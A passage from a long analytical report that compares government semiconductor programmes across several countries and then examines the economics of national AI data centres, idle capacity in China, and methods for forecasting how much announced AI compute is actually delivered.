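Suppose two of a factor's six cells are ambiguous, and the coder fills them in to suit the result. Only the other four cells can then contradict the theory, so an irrelevant factor has a 1 in 16 chance of fitting, and two or three of the 40 would fit by chance.

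Some of the results are also disputable. Nearly everyone would agree on those for Korea, Taiwan and India. But Japan's firms may have succeeded without the project, SEMATECH's members recovered mostly for other reasons, and China's programme is unfinished. If only three results are certain, an irrelevant factor has a one in eight chance of matching them all, so about five of the 40 factors would match by chance. Cherif and colleagues even count Singapore's Chartered Semiconductor, which its owner gave up on, among their four "champions", although they also describe its decline and sale.

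The sample is also biased toward famous cases. People write about TSMC because it succeeded and about Wuhan HSMC because it failed spectacularly. Suppose 30 governments had spun chip plants out of public laboratories and two of the plants had become world leaders. Someone who read only about those two would conclude that spin-offs work.

Finally, the six programmes influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. The Americans modelled SEMATECH on the VLSI project, and Korea benefited from a trade agreement prompted by Japan's success.

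### Contrasts inside one country

Comparing programmes within one country controls for some differences, such as wages, schools and the quality of officials. Taiwan's public laboratory spun off both TSMC and Vanguard with a minority state stake, but only TSMC entered a business without established rivals. Japan's 1970s consortium helped firms that were already close to the lead, but later consortia could not help firms whose main problem was cost. India attracted sponsors without enough money when it offered to cover a quarter of a fab's cost, and attracted Tata when it offered half, with state subsidies on top.

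The market opening seems to explain Taiwan's outcome, and the condition of the firms seems to explain Japan's. India's outcome is harder to explain because a global chip shortage had drawn Tata's interest before the government improved its offer.

### Programmes outside the six

Applying the factors to programmes that were not used to choose them is a harder test, although anyone who does so today already knows how those programmes turned out.

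| Programme | Capable firm with its own money at risk | Market test | Support that can outlast a downturn | Result | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: Silterra, from 1995 | No | Weak | Yes | Small foundry, which the state sold in 2021 | RM5.5 billion in losses, 2008–17 |
| Singapore: Chartered, 1987–2009 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Third-largest foundry, but unprofitable | Net cost unknown |
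| Brazil: CEITEC, from 2008 | No | Weak | No | Production stopped | Several hundred million reais |
| Israel: Intel's fabs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decades of production | About $600 million for one fab in the 1990s |
| Israel: Tower | Partly | Yes | Yes | Survived, now growing | Up to $250 million for its second fab |
| Europe: memory and research projects, 1984–96 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lost memory, gained in tools | About $4 billion planned for the largest, roughly half of it public |
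| Europe: Chips Act, from 2023 | Varies by plant | Partly | Unclear | Far from its target | €43 billion, public and private |

**Malaysia** copied Taiwan's method by founding a public laboratory, MIMOS, in 1985 and later spinning off a foundry, Silterra. REFSA reports that Silterra began production in 2001, during the dotcom bust, and then went through a series of chief executives. The state investment fund Khazanah kept paying. According to The Edge Malaysia's *Has Khazanah applied to amend SilTerra's local shareholding requirement?* (2020), the fund's former head put the damage at RM5.5 billion, about $1.3 billion, over nine years. REFSA gives total losses of RM8 billion by 2021 but says that Khazanah had put in only RM2 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile, but Khazanah sold Silterra for less than 14% of even the smallest one, at RM273 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's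 *Khazanah sells Silterra to DNex and China-based Equity Fund for RM273 mil* (2021).

Silterra had a patient owner for two decades and still failed, so patience alone is not enough. Its licence required local investors to hold at least 55% of the shares, which made a sale to a foreign chipmaker harder. Thorbecke blames the choice of managers and the government's habit of supporting favoured firms that performed badly. One of his examples, Malaysia's decision to pass over Loh Kin Wah, is weak because Qimonda, the German memory maker Loh had run, went bankrupt in 2009.

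Silterra's condition under its new owners is unclear. The majority owner, DNeX, lost RM318 million in 2025 after writing down the value of its chip and energy businesses by a combined RM429.5 million, according to The Star's *Impairment drags DNeX further into the red in 2025* (2026). DNeX calls the write-downs accounting adjustments, and it would apparently have made a profit without them.

Thorbecke also argues that the threat of invasion united Korea and Taiwan behind their industries, and that Malaysia faced no such threat. This explanation fits those three countries well, but India has fought wars with two of its neighbours, and those wars did not lead it to build a fab.

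**Singapore** is a more worrying case for the table. Chartered started in the same year as TSMC and also made chips for other companies. It had foreign technology and excellent infrastructure, and in 2006 seven of its twelve directors were foreigners. The government expected it to compete without special favours. Cherif and colleagues report that subsidies covered only $12.1 million of the $120 million Chartered spent on research in 2004. An analyst quoted in The Edge Malaysia's *Temasek's Chartered Semicon sale speeds chip industry exit* said that Chartered was good at winning customers and developing technology but had too little capacity to make money from them.

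The state could have paid for more capacity, but Chartered had struggled to make a profit for 22 years. In 2009 the state holding company Temasek agreed to sell its 62% stake to an Abu Dhabi fund. Semiconductor Digest (2009) valued all of Chartered's equity at about US$1.8 billion, so Temasek's stake was worth about $1.1 billion. Singapore lost its foundry but got some money back and kept a chip industry, much of it built by foreign companies. At the time of the sale, its economic development agency reported that the country had 14 wafer plants and about 11% of world chip sales. A government would call this a success if it wanted jobs and exports, but not if it wanted a national champion.

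**Brazil's** project struggled despite a modest first target. The state company CEITEC, in Porto Alegre, made simple chips for radio-frequency identification tags. In 2020 the government decided to close it. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, then examined whether the closure was lawful, and the next government reversed the decision. By then CEITEC's staff had fallen from a peak of 184 to about 60, too few to keep up production, according to Brasil de Fato. The government is now refitting the plant to make silicon carbide chips, which handle high power.

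CEITEC lost political support before it could show much, so its case is poor evidence about its product or engineers. Demand was not the problem, since Brazil imported $5.96 billion of chips in 2025 and about $5 billion in the first seven months of 2026 (Sousa, 2026, *Mesmo com demanda, por que Brasil não consegue produzir chips?*).

**Israel** mostly paid a strong foreign company to come. Intel opened a fab in Jerusalem in 1985, and in the 1990s the government gave it about $600 million towards a $1.6 billion plant at Kiryat Gat. Tower, a local foundry, is a closer match for Silterra. It built its second fab with state grants during the slump after the dotcom boom, and survived because its banks turned part of their loans into claims on its shares. In the last quarter of 2025 it had record sales of $440 million and a gross profit of $118 million, helped by demand for chips that send data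 as light (Converge Digest's *Tower Boosts Silicon Photonics Investment to $920M on 1.6T Demand* (2026)). Tower's backers were patient, but they were also lucky, because nobody could have predicted in 2001 that data centres would need so many of these chips.

**Europe** is the most awkward case. In 1984 Siemens and Philips began a joint memory project with German and Dutch public money, and a larger research programme, JESSI, ran from 1989 to 1996. The firms were big, technically strong and paying a large part of the cost, so Europe would have scored about as well as Japan. Siemens nevertheless had to buy a 1M DRAM design from Toshiba to keep up, and Philips gave up its part of the memory work in 1990. Some people would still count the effort as a success, because Siemens and its successors stayed in DRAM for about two decades, until Qimonda went bankrupt.

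Europe's largest gain was in chipmaking tools, as in Japan and the United States. ASML, which Philips co-founded in 1984, received some of the same research money, but that money can explain only a small part of its success, because ASML didn't overtake its Japanese rivals until years later. Still, three research programmes on three continents seem to have helped toolmakers for longer than they helped memory makers. This is perhaps the pattern in these cases least likely to be a coincidence.

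The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aims for 20% of the world market by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission forecast a share of 11.7% in 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022. Germany had promised Intel about €10 billion for a plant in Magdeburg, but Intel was losing money heavily and cancelled the plant in July 2025. TSMC's plant in Dresden went ahead with a €5 billion subsidy. Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which will buy its chips, together own 30% of it. The subsidy covers half of the Dresden plant's cost, while Intel's would have covered about a third. The more generous terms may have mattered, but Intel's finances probably mattered more.

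### Ranking the factors

A condition is a factor that every successful programme had, while a helpful factor only raises the odds of success or lowers the cost. The factors below are ranked by how good the evidence is for the role each is given.

| Rank | Factor | Role | Best evidence | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capable firm with its own money at risk | Condition | Missing in India, Malaysia and Brazil | Europe had it and lost memory |
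| 2 | Access to working technology | Condition | Goldberg and colleagues found no exception outside the United States | Most failures had it too |
| 3 | Support that can outlast a downturn | Condition in memory, a help elsewhere | Samsung in 1985 and 1986 | Silterra |
| 4 | Market opening | Helps a great deal | TSMC compared with Vanguard | Korea's came after the decision |
| 5 | Market test | Helps by limiting losses | India and Singapore compared with Malaysia | India had one and got no fab |
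| 6 | Reliable infrastructure | Condition, on engineering grounds | The 2021 storm that shut plants in Texas | Nearly every programme had it |
| 7 | Modest first target | May help | Taiwan's old RCA process | CEITEC |
| 8 | Size of subsidy | Helps a strong sponsor | Tata's fab in India | The Big Fund, Intel in Magdeburg |

The second row drops the words "near-frontier" because Taiwan started with an outdated process.

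It is hard to prove that a factor is necessary for success, because only a programme that succeeded without it could refute the claim, and there are just three clear successes here: Korea, Taiwan and Intel in Israel. If half of all programmes have some irrelevant factor, there is a one in eight chance that all three successes have it. If four-fifths have it, as may be true of reliable infrastructure, the chance is about one in two. The infrastructure row is therefore based on an engineering fact, that a fab ruins wafers whenever the power fails.

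The first row has support beyond the count of cases, because a capable firm with its own money at risk is a good judge of a plan. Private investment is weaker evidence of a good plan if officials had to force it. Cherif and colleagues report that Taiwan's economics ministry threatened reluctant investors in TSMC with tax audits and the loss of government contracts. Philips faced no such threats, so its investment was much better evidence.

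Lacking such a firm predicted failure better than having one predicted success. Silterra, CEITEC and India's two groups all lacked one, and none built a lasting business for its sponsor. Results varied widely among programmes that had one. Samsung came to lead in memory chips, while Siemens retreated from them.

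## Is building AI data centres like building a chip industry?

A government that wants AI compute can buy accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do the calculations for AI models, and put them in a data centre. Other governments want to make accelerators at home, and some plans confuse the two aims. According to 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), China's central government asked for computing power under its own control, and local officials responded by building data centres because they could count the racks and report the money invested.

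### Making the accelerators

The record of chip programmes applies directly to making accelerators, which need a process node close to the frontier. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which makes up 63% of their component cost, according to *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. A country that wanted to make accelerators entirely by itself would need both an advanced foundry and a DRAM maker.

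A country's own data centres would give its foundry little work. Engineers measure data centres by their electric power, and a gigawatt is roughly what Seattle uses. The broker Bernstein estimated that, for one generation of Nvidia machines, the foundry making the chips received about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, less than 3% of the total cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. At that rate, a country that added a gigawatt every year would give its foundry about $1.1 billion in annual sales, far too little to support a leading-edge fab. Like TSMC, the foundry would have to find customers abroad.

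China has such a foundry, SMIC, but 虎嗅网 estimates that it can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which uses the company's own accelerators, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Buying them

Published costs per gigawatt of data centre capacity vary partly because analysts define a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI counts only the power used by the computers and puts the up-front cost at $38 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) counts the power used by the whole site, including cooling, and puts it at $41 billion, which would be about $49 billion on Epoch AI's definition.

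Bernstein's estimate for Nvidia's newest machines was $47 billion in June 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. The accelerators, without their memory, made up about 30% of this, and the complete racks of computers made up 68%.

| | Leading-edge fab | One-gigawatt AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cost up front | Above $20 billion | About $35–49 billion |
| Share spent on machines | 70–80% | About two-thirds |
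| Time to build | About 20 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States | Under two years for the largest sites, if power is available |
| Useful life of the machines | Often many years after the owner has written them off | Disputed, from one to six years |
| Staff | Many process engineers | Few once the site is running |
| Costs that fall with local experience | Most of the cost of a working chip | Mainly buildings and power equipment |

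The fab construction times run from permits and design to the first wafers, and come from Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte, quoted in Semiconductor Digest. Data centres can go up much faster. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 site in 122 days, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Bernstein estimates that the largest data centres employ eight to ten people. That seems too few to include guards and repair crews, but wages are a small part of the annual cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital, and that everything except capital and electricity accounts for only about $0.3 billion of that.

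Local experience matters much less for a data centre than for a fab. Blaschitz says that fab buildings cost about twice as much in America as in Taiwan, and TechSpot attributes Taiwan's advantage mainly to experience. Data centre builders can presumably learn too, but the building and its equipment are only about a third of a data centre's cost. If local experience made that part 20% cheaper, it would save about $3 billion per gigawatt on Bernstein's June figures.

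By October, Bernstein had cut its estimate of the cost of each rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory prices and storage (金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026)). At June's figure of 3,557 racks per gigawatt, this change alone lowers the estimate by $5.6 billion per gigawatt, without any contribution from local builders.

### Permission, power and paying users

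ITRI needed three years to learn RCA's chipmaking process. The buyer of an AI data centre can order racks of 72 connected accelerators and hire a foreign company to run the site. The operator still has to learn how to cool the machines with liquid and keep thousands of them working together, but it does not need to know how to make chips.

A country building AI data centres needs permission to buy the best accelerators, because American export controls cover them. Chinese companies have got round the controls by renting accelerators in foreign data centres, a practice that a November 2026 rule is meant to restrict.

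Power is often harder to get than land. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that getting grid capacity, transmission lines and permits can take several years, so a site may wait much longer for electricity than for its buildings. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts would be about 5% of America's average power generation but 90% of Britain's, so a single one-gigawatt site would use about 3% of British power.

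Finally, data centres need paying customers. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that lenders finance data centres because companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sign long leases. AI developers without a credit rating usually rent through these companies. A government that builds before it has tenants takes a risk that private lenders normally avoid. Japan has taken a similar risk with Rapidus.

AI data centres can serve distant users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a language model takes around ten seconds to generate a long answer. A small country could therefore sell computing to the world, as Taiwan sold foundry services, but its own companies could just as easily rent computing abroad.

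### What an idle accelerator costs

A fab that fails after opening makes chips that nobody will buy at a price that covers their cost, whereas a failed data centre stands idle while its machines lose value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt. If the hardware lasts five years, each gigawatt of it loses an average of $500 million in value a month.

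The important number is therefore utilisation, the share of hours in which an accelerator does useful work. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion and holds about 84,000 accelerators. The example below uses these assumptions for each one:

- Its share of the computing equipment costs $66,000.
- Its share of the buildings and power equipment costs $31,000 and lasts 20 years.
- Electricity, repairs and other running costs come to $1,800 a year, in line with Epoch AI's model.
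- Capital costs 8% a year.

| Life of the computing equipment | Total cost per year | Cost per used hour at 80% utilisation | Cost per used hour at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $21,500 | $3.07 | $12.26 |
| Three years | $30,600 | $4.36 | $17.45 |

At 20% utilisation each used hour costs four times as much, because almost all the costs are fixed. Using less electricity would take only about 50 cents off the $12.26.

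How long the equipment lasts matters less than utilisation here, but people disagree about it more. Bernstein reports that companies write off their servers over four to six years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* finds that technical analyses point to a lifespan of one to three years, partly because heat wears chips out and new chips are much better.

Rental prices suggest that AI accelerators stay useful for more than three years. In October 2026 companies still paid $2.74 an hour to rent Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). However, if a site has limited power, it can be worth replacing old accelerators that still work, because Nvidia's newest racks do about 2.3 times as many calculations per kilowatt as the previous generation.

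### China's idle data centres

The most evidence of idle state-backed capacity comes from China. In 2023 several ministries issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set targets for each year to 2025. TechSpot, summarising an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that developers announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Many owners planned to rent out GPUs for training AI models. When demand fell short, project managers tried to sell their spare GPUs and found few buyers.

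The early figures for idle capacity were alarming but unreliable. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a utilisation rate below 5%, but that figure covers ordinary processors in companies' private servers. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats a claim from Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of new computing resources were unused.

Better figures exist for 2025. A state research academy counted 3.8 billion accelerator-hours of AI computing available in China, of which 1.4 billion (37%) were used, 虎嗅网 reports. A research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur puts average utilisation at about 30%. But 430,000 accelerators could supply 3.8 billion hours in a year, and SMIC alone may make six times that many AI chips in 2026. The count therefore probably leaves out most of the machines that large technology companies run for themselves. Alibaba's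 chief executive says hardly any accelerators in its cloud are idle.

The industry ministry gives a much higher figure, 71.4% for all computing facilities in mid-2026 (Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026)). Utilisation may have risen since 2025, but the ministry may also be measuring something else. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that operators should distinguish between the shares of accelerators installed in racks, allocated to customers and doing productive work (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026)). If customers had rented 71% of accelerators and used them half the time, effective utilisation would be about 36%, close to the academy's figure.

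China's national Eastern Data, Western Computing scheme encouraged data centres in the energy-rich west to serve the east, but cheap electricity did not bring users. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* blames the scheme for speculative building and rivalry between local governments. Distance was probably not the main problem, since most AI work can run far from its users. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that weaker chips sit unused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling, while advanced ones are scarce.

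Local governments nevertheless kept building. 虎嗅网 explains that officials are judged on investment, racks and theoretical computing speed, which don't fall when a site has no customers. Much of the money comes from local-government financing companies that are deep in debt. The Wuhan HSMC chip project grew out of the same kind of local ambition. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. In July a new 5.1 billion yuan centre broke ground in Gansu province. Work on another in Guangzhou had stopped early in the year for lack of money.

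The central government is trying to make better use of existing data centres. TechRadar describes a plan to pool spare capacity and schedule it through one national cloud, with standard connections by 2028. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the new five-year plan no longer mentions data centres and refers instead to "computing power", which it links to the electricity system. Pooling should help centres whose only problem is a lack of local customers, but it cannot make a weak chip suitable for training a large model.

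Some people hope the idle centres will prove useful later. Sixth Tone compares them to dark fibre, the optical cables that telecoms companies laid before there was enough demand, and reports that a centre in Zhengzhou gives local firms free computing vouchers. The comparison fits the centres' power connections better than their accelerators, which become obsolete much sooner than cables. The buildings may also need expensive changes to house new hardware, because an ordinary rack uses 5 to 10 kilowatts and one of Nvidia's newest racks uses 220.

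### Does scarcity excuse a badly run site?

The opposing view is that even a badly run data centre is worth having because compute is now so scarce. Scott (2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its prices for four kinds of Nvidia GPU by 17% to 21% from October 2026. A Tencent executive said at a conference in Shanghai that demand for computing in China was growing three times as fast as supply.

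Rental prices give this view some support. In late November Nvidia's B300, the type of accelerator in Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus, rented for about $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the campus would break even at about 23% utilisation. A government that bought the right machines could leave them idle about three-quarters of the time and still recover its money, as long as the price held.

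If the price fell to the $2.74 that an H100 earns, the break-even point would rise to about 90%. Rents for most accelerators will presumably fall as the H100's did when newer chips replace them, so high rents in the first year or two have to help pay for later years. A site that takes two years to find customers misses the period when its chips would earn the most.

Scarcity also makes unused capacity more expensive. At $10.85 an hour, running the campus at 20% of capacity instead of 80% would lose about $4.8 billion in rent a year, more than half of what the campus cost to build. Scarcity did not fill China's empty data centres, which had the wrong chips or nobody able to connect them to the companies that were short of compute.

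The shortage may also be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in recent weeks. The surplus may be temporary, since the rental price of the B200, a slightly older chip than the B300, rose in the last week of November. But a government that orders accelerators during a shortage pays high prices and may not have them running until the shortage is over, much as Samsung's first DRAMs reached the market at a bad time.

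## How should national AI compute plans be forecast?

A government that orders accelerators during a shortage needs to know when they will be running, but its own schedule is a poor guide because large projects usually cost more and take longer than their planners expect. Forecasters can do better by checking how similar projects turned out and splitting the plan into steps that can each go wrong.

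### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished between the inside and outside views in forecasting. A planner taking the inside view adds up estimates for each step of the project, while one taking the outside view looks at how similar projects turned out. The inside view tends to be too optimistic because plans leave out problems nobody foresaw, such as lawsuits and faulty deliveries.

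Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a method called reference-class forecasting. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out three steps. The planner collects comparable past projects (the reference class), works out how far each one missed its forecast, and adjusts the new forecast to match. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes the first practical use, on an Edinburgh tram line in 2004. The method raised the planners' cost estimate from £320 million to £400 million, which should be enough in four cases out of five.

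Such corrections are often large. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg puts the average cost overrun at about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Competition for funding can make overruns worse. If ten cities propose identical trams and a ministry picks the cheapest bid, it will probably pick the city that underestimated its costs the most.

An AI data centre combines a building, a power project and an IT project. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compared IT with 22 other kinds of project and found it uniquely risky, mainly because a few IT projects overrun enormously. Buying servers is the safer part, since the seller quotes a price. Getting thousands of accelerators to work together for paying customers is more like the IT projects that go badly wrong.

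The best available guide to how much of a national AI compute plan will be delivered is the record of other data centres. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) compares expected with delivered capacity in four sets of figures, mostly for 2024, and finds that between 38% and 70% was delivered. Two of the four percentages understate delivery. The 52% for Europe's main markets compares nine months of deliveries with a full-year forecast, and at the same pace the full year would have reached about 70%. The 38% for Asia compares one year's deliveries with the average yearly growth in a projection to 2030, although growth will probably be faster in the later years. About 60% to 70% is a fairer starting point, but even that range is based on analysts' near-term forecasts, and governments often announce plans for much later.

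Power causes many of the delays. Ansar and colleagues report that an American grid connection took more than four years on average, but that figure seems to come from power plants waiting to join the grid, so it is only a rough guide to data centres. Equipment lead times are more direct evidence. The Daily Star's *How Big Tech’s $630b AI splurge will fall short* reports that transformers can take up to 100 weeks to arrive in Europe and that nearly 60% of data centre projects slipped by more than three months in a single year.

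Delays depend heavily on who is building. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a range for the whole industry, and the paper behind it cites a count by the research firm Sightline. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, says this count misses most construction. Sightline found about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, but SemiAnalysis says two big cloud companies alone are building more than that. It thinks Sightline mostly tracks publicly announced megaprojects, many by inexperienced developers. A national plan run by a new state company probably belongs in the same group as those megaprojects.

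### What an announced sum leaves out

An announced sum often combines money that exists with money that planners hope to attract. In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for seven AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories, at a total cost of €30 billion. The public share is €10 billion, and the European Commission would like private investors to add the other €20 billion, according to *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion is committed.

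The announced sum may also be too small to build what was promised. Each of the seven gigafactories should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, or at least 700,000 in all. The example campus in the last section cost about $97,000 per accelerator, including its share of the buildings. At that price, the seven sites would cost about €60 billion, twice the announced sum. Cheaper chips or smaller first phases could close the gap, but either would mean less computing power.

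Companies exaggerate too. Ansar and colleagues explain that developers file several grid requests for one project because a place in the queue is cheap, and that firms announce big plans to impress investors or discourage rivals. But announcements can also be too low. The same paper lists Stargate, a $500 billion American plan, under cancellations because it had shrunk to one small data centre by mid-2025, but the article it cites for this was about a 4.5-gigawatt expansion of Stargate.

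### A chain of four fractions

A forecaster can turn an announcement into an estimate by asking how much of it survives each step:

usable compute = announced capacity × share financed × share supplied with chips × share powered by the date × share used

A forecast can multiply the shares of a plan that are financed, supplied with chips, powered and used, with each share applying only to what passed the step before. Suppose a country announces 1 gigawatt and finds money for 70% of it. Chips arrive for 80% of the financed part, 60% of the supplied part has power by the forecast date, and customers use half of what is running. The result is 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168 gigawatts, about a sixth of the announcement.

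Forecasters will count some failures twice if they forget that each share is conditional on the earlier steps. If 80% of the financed capacity has chips and 60% has power, multiplying the two gives an estimate of 48% running. But operators send chips to sites that have power, so every powered site may also have chips. In that case 60% is running, and the correct share for the power step is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%.

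The smallest share matters most, because it leaves the most room for improvement.

| Step | Share | Usable gigawatts if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Financed | 0.7 | 0.240 |
| Supplied with chips | 0.8 | 0.210 |
| Powered by the date | 0.6 | 0.280 |
| Used | 0.5 | 0.336 |

Finding customers for every idle accelerator would double the compute in use. Expanding the plan from 1 gigawatt to 2 would do the same, but at twice the cost.

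Small errors compound along the chain. If one share is wrong by a fifth, the answer lies between about 0.13 and 0.20 gigawatts. If all four are typically wrong by a fifth, independently of one another, the usual range is about 0.11 to 0.25. The errors may also have a common cause. For example, a slump in demand for AI would both deter lenders and empty the data centres. If all four shares were a fifth too high or too low together, the range would be 0.07 to 0.35.

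The factors that mattered in the chip programmes each bear mainly on one step.

| Step | Factors from the chip record | Early sign to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Financed | A capable firm with its own money at risk; support that can outlast a downturn; size of subsidy, which helps a strong sponsor | Signed loans and shares paid for in cash |
| Supplied with chips | Access to working technology | Export licences with delivery dates, or output of high-bandwidth memory if the accelerators are home-made |
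| Powered by the date | Reliable infrastructure; a modest first target | Transformers on order, and a first phase small enough for existing power lines |
| Used | A market test; a market opening | Long leases from customers who could rent elsewhere |

A letter of intent is a bad sign to rely on at any step, as India's two fab groups showed.

### The record on Huawei's chips

Forecasts of Chinese accelerators are a useful test because several people predicted how many Ascend chips Huawei would make, and their predictions can now be compared with later estimates. The first row of the table comes from TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The second comes from testimony to Congress reported in Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The next two come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis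 article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), and McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*.

| Forecaster | Made in | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, a securities firm | May 2025 | 700,000 | No forecast |
| Jeffrey Kessler, US Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | No forecast |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
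| McGuire | December 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The official forecast was the least accurate. The market researcher IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2025, so Huawei passed Kessler's limit for the whole year around the time he testified. Kessler may have meant only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei was using stockpiled parts from TSMC and Samsung. He also enforces export controls, which gives him a reason to believe that they work.

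McGuire's middle case for 2025, made near the end of that year, was half the later estimate. McGuire may have gone too low partly by misreading a source. He cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues gave almost that range for 2026.

Patel and colleagues forecast Huawei's accelerator numbers accurately for 2025 but far too low for 2026. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). That is about twice what Patel and colleagues had predicted for the whole year. They expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back, and they judged the shortage well, since Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will supply about 240,000 Ascends in 2026.

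But Huawei found ways around the shortage. It designed the 950PR, one version of its new chip, for slower memory that Patel and colleagues had called unsuitable for leading AI models. The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. About 500,000 more chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in.

The workaround made the chips weaker. Epoch AI compares accelerators by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power on paper. By that measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's output for the year equals 23 million, so Huawei makes a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. McGuire had forecast just under 3% in the middle case and 4% in the high one, so the forecast of relative computing power was much more accurate than the forecast of the number of chips.

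A shortage that looks like a hard limit on chip production often leads instead to worse chips at a higher price. Epoch AI now expects Huawei's share to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. This forecast depends on the same shortage that misled Patel and colleagues, so it needs a wide margin of error.

### China

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's central government announced a target of 300 EFLOPS of computing (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second) by 2025. It has probably met the target, since Xinhua reported 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing by mid-2026, although the two figures may count calculations of different precision. Neither figure measures how much the machines are used.

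Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks one site using satellite images of cooling towers and parked cars. It dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. By August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts running, and Epoch AI projects 351 megawatts in early 2028. In a small piece of reference-class forecasting, Epoch AI counts only about 76,000 of the 100,000 accelerators that the next large building can reportedly hold, because the area's racks are about 76% occupied.

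Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the 946-megawatt Colossus 2 but uses 18% as much power. A Huawei data centre therefore provides about 40% as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2, so comparing national plans in gigawatts overstates China's relative computing capacity.

Foreign chips are still important in China. Nvidia had 34% of the country's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese firms therefore had at most 66%, still well short of the 90% that analysts forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Smuggling adds more foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of all Chinese AI compute through 2025, with a very wide range.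 Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

The American rules of November 2026 are meant to close some of these routes. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

Chips and use are therefore China's weak steps. The forecast should rise if Huawei delivers its next chips in volume. McGuire, using Huawei's 2025 plans, expected the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, but Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that one version is now due in the first quarter of that year. A launch date is weak evidence of volume, so memory output would be a better sign. The forecast should fall if the new rules stop the smuggling, or if local governments keep opening centres without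 customers. An audited count of working hours would settle much of the argument about use, which current estimates put between about 30% and 71%.

### The European Union

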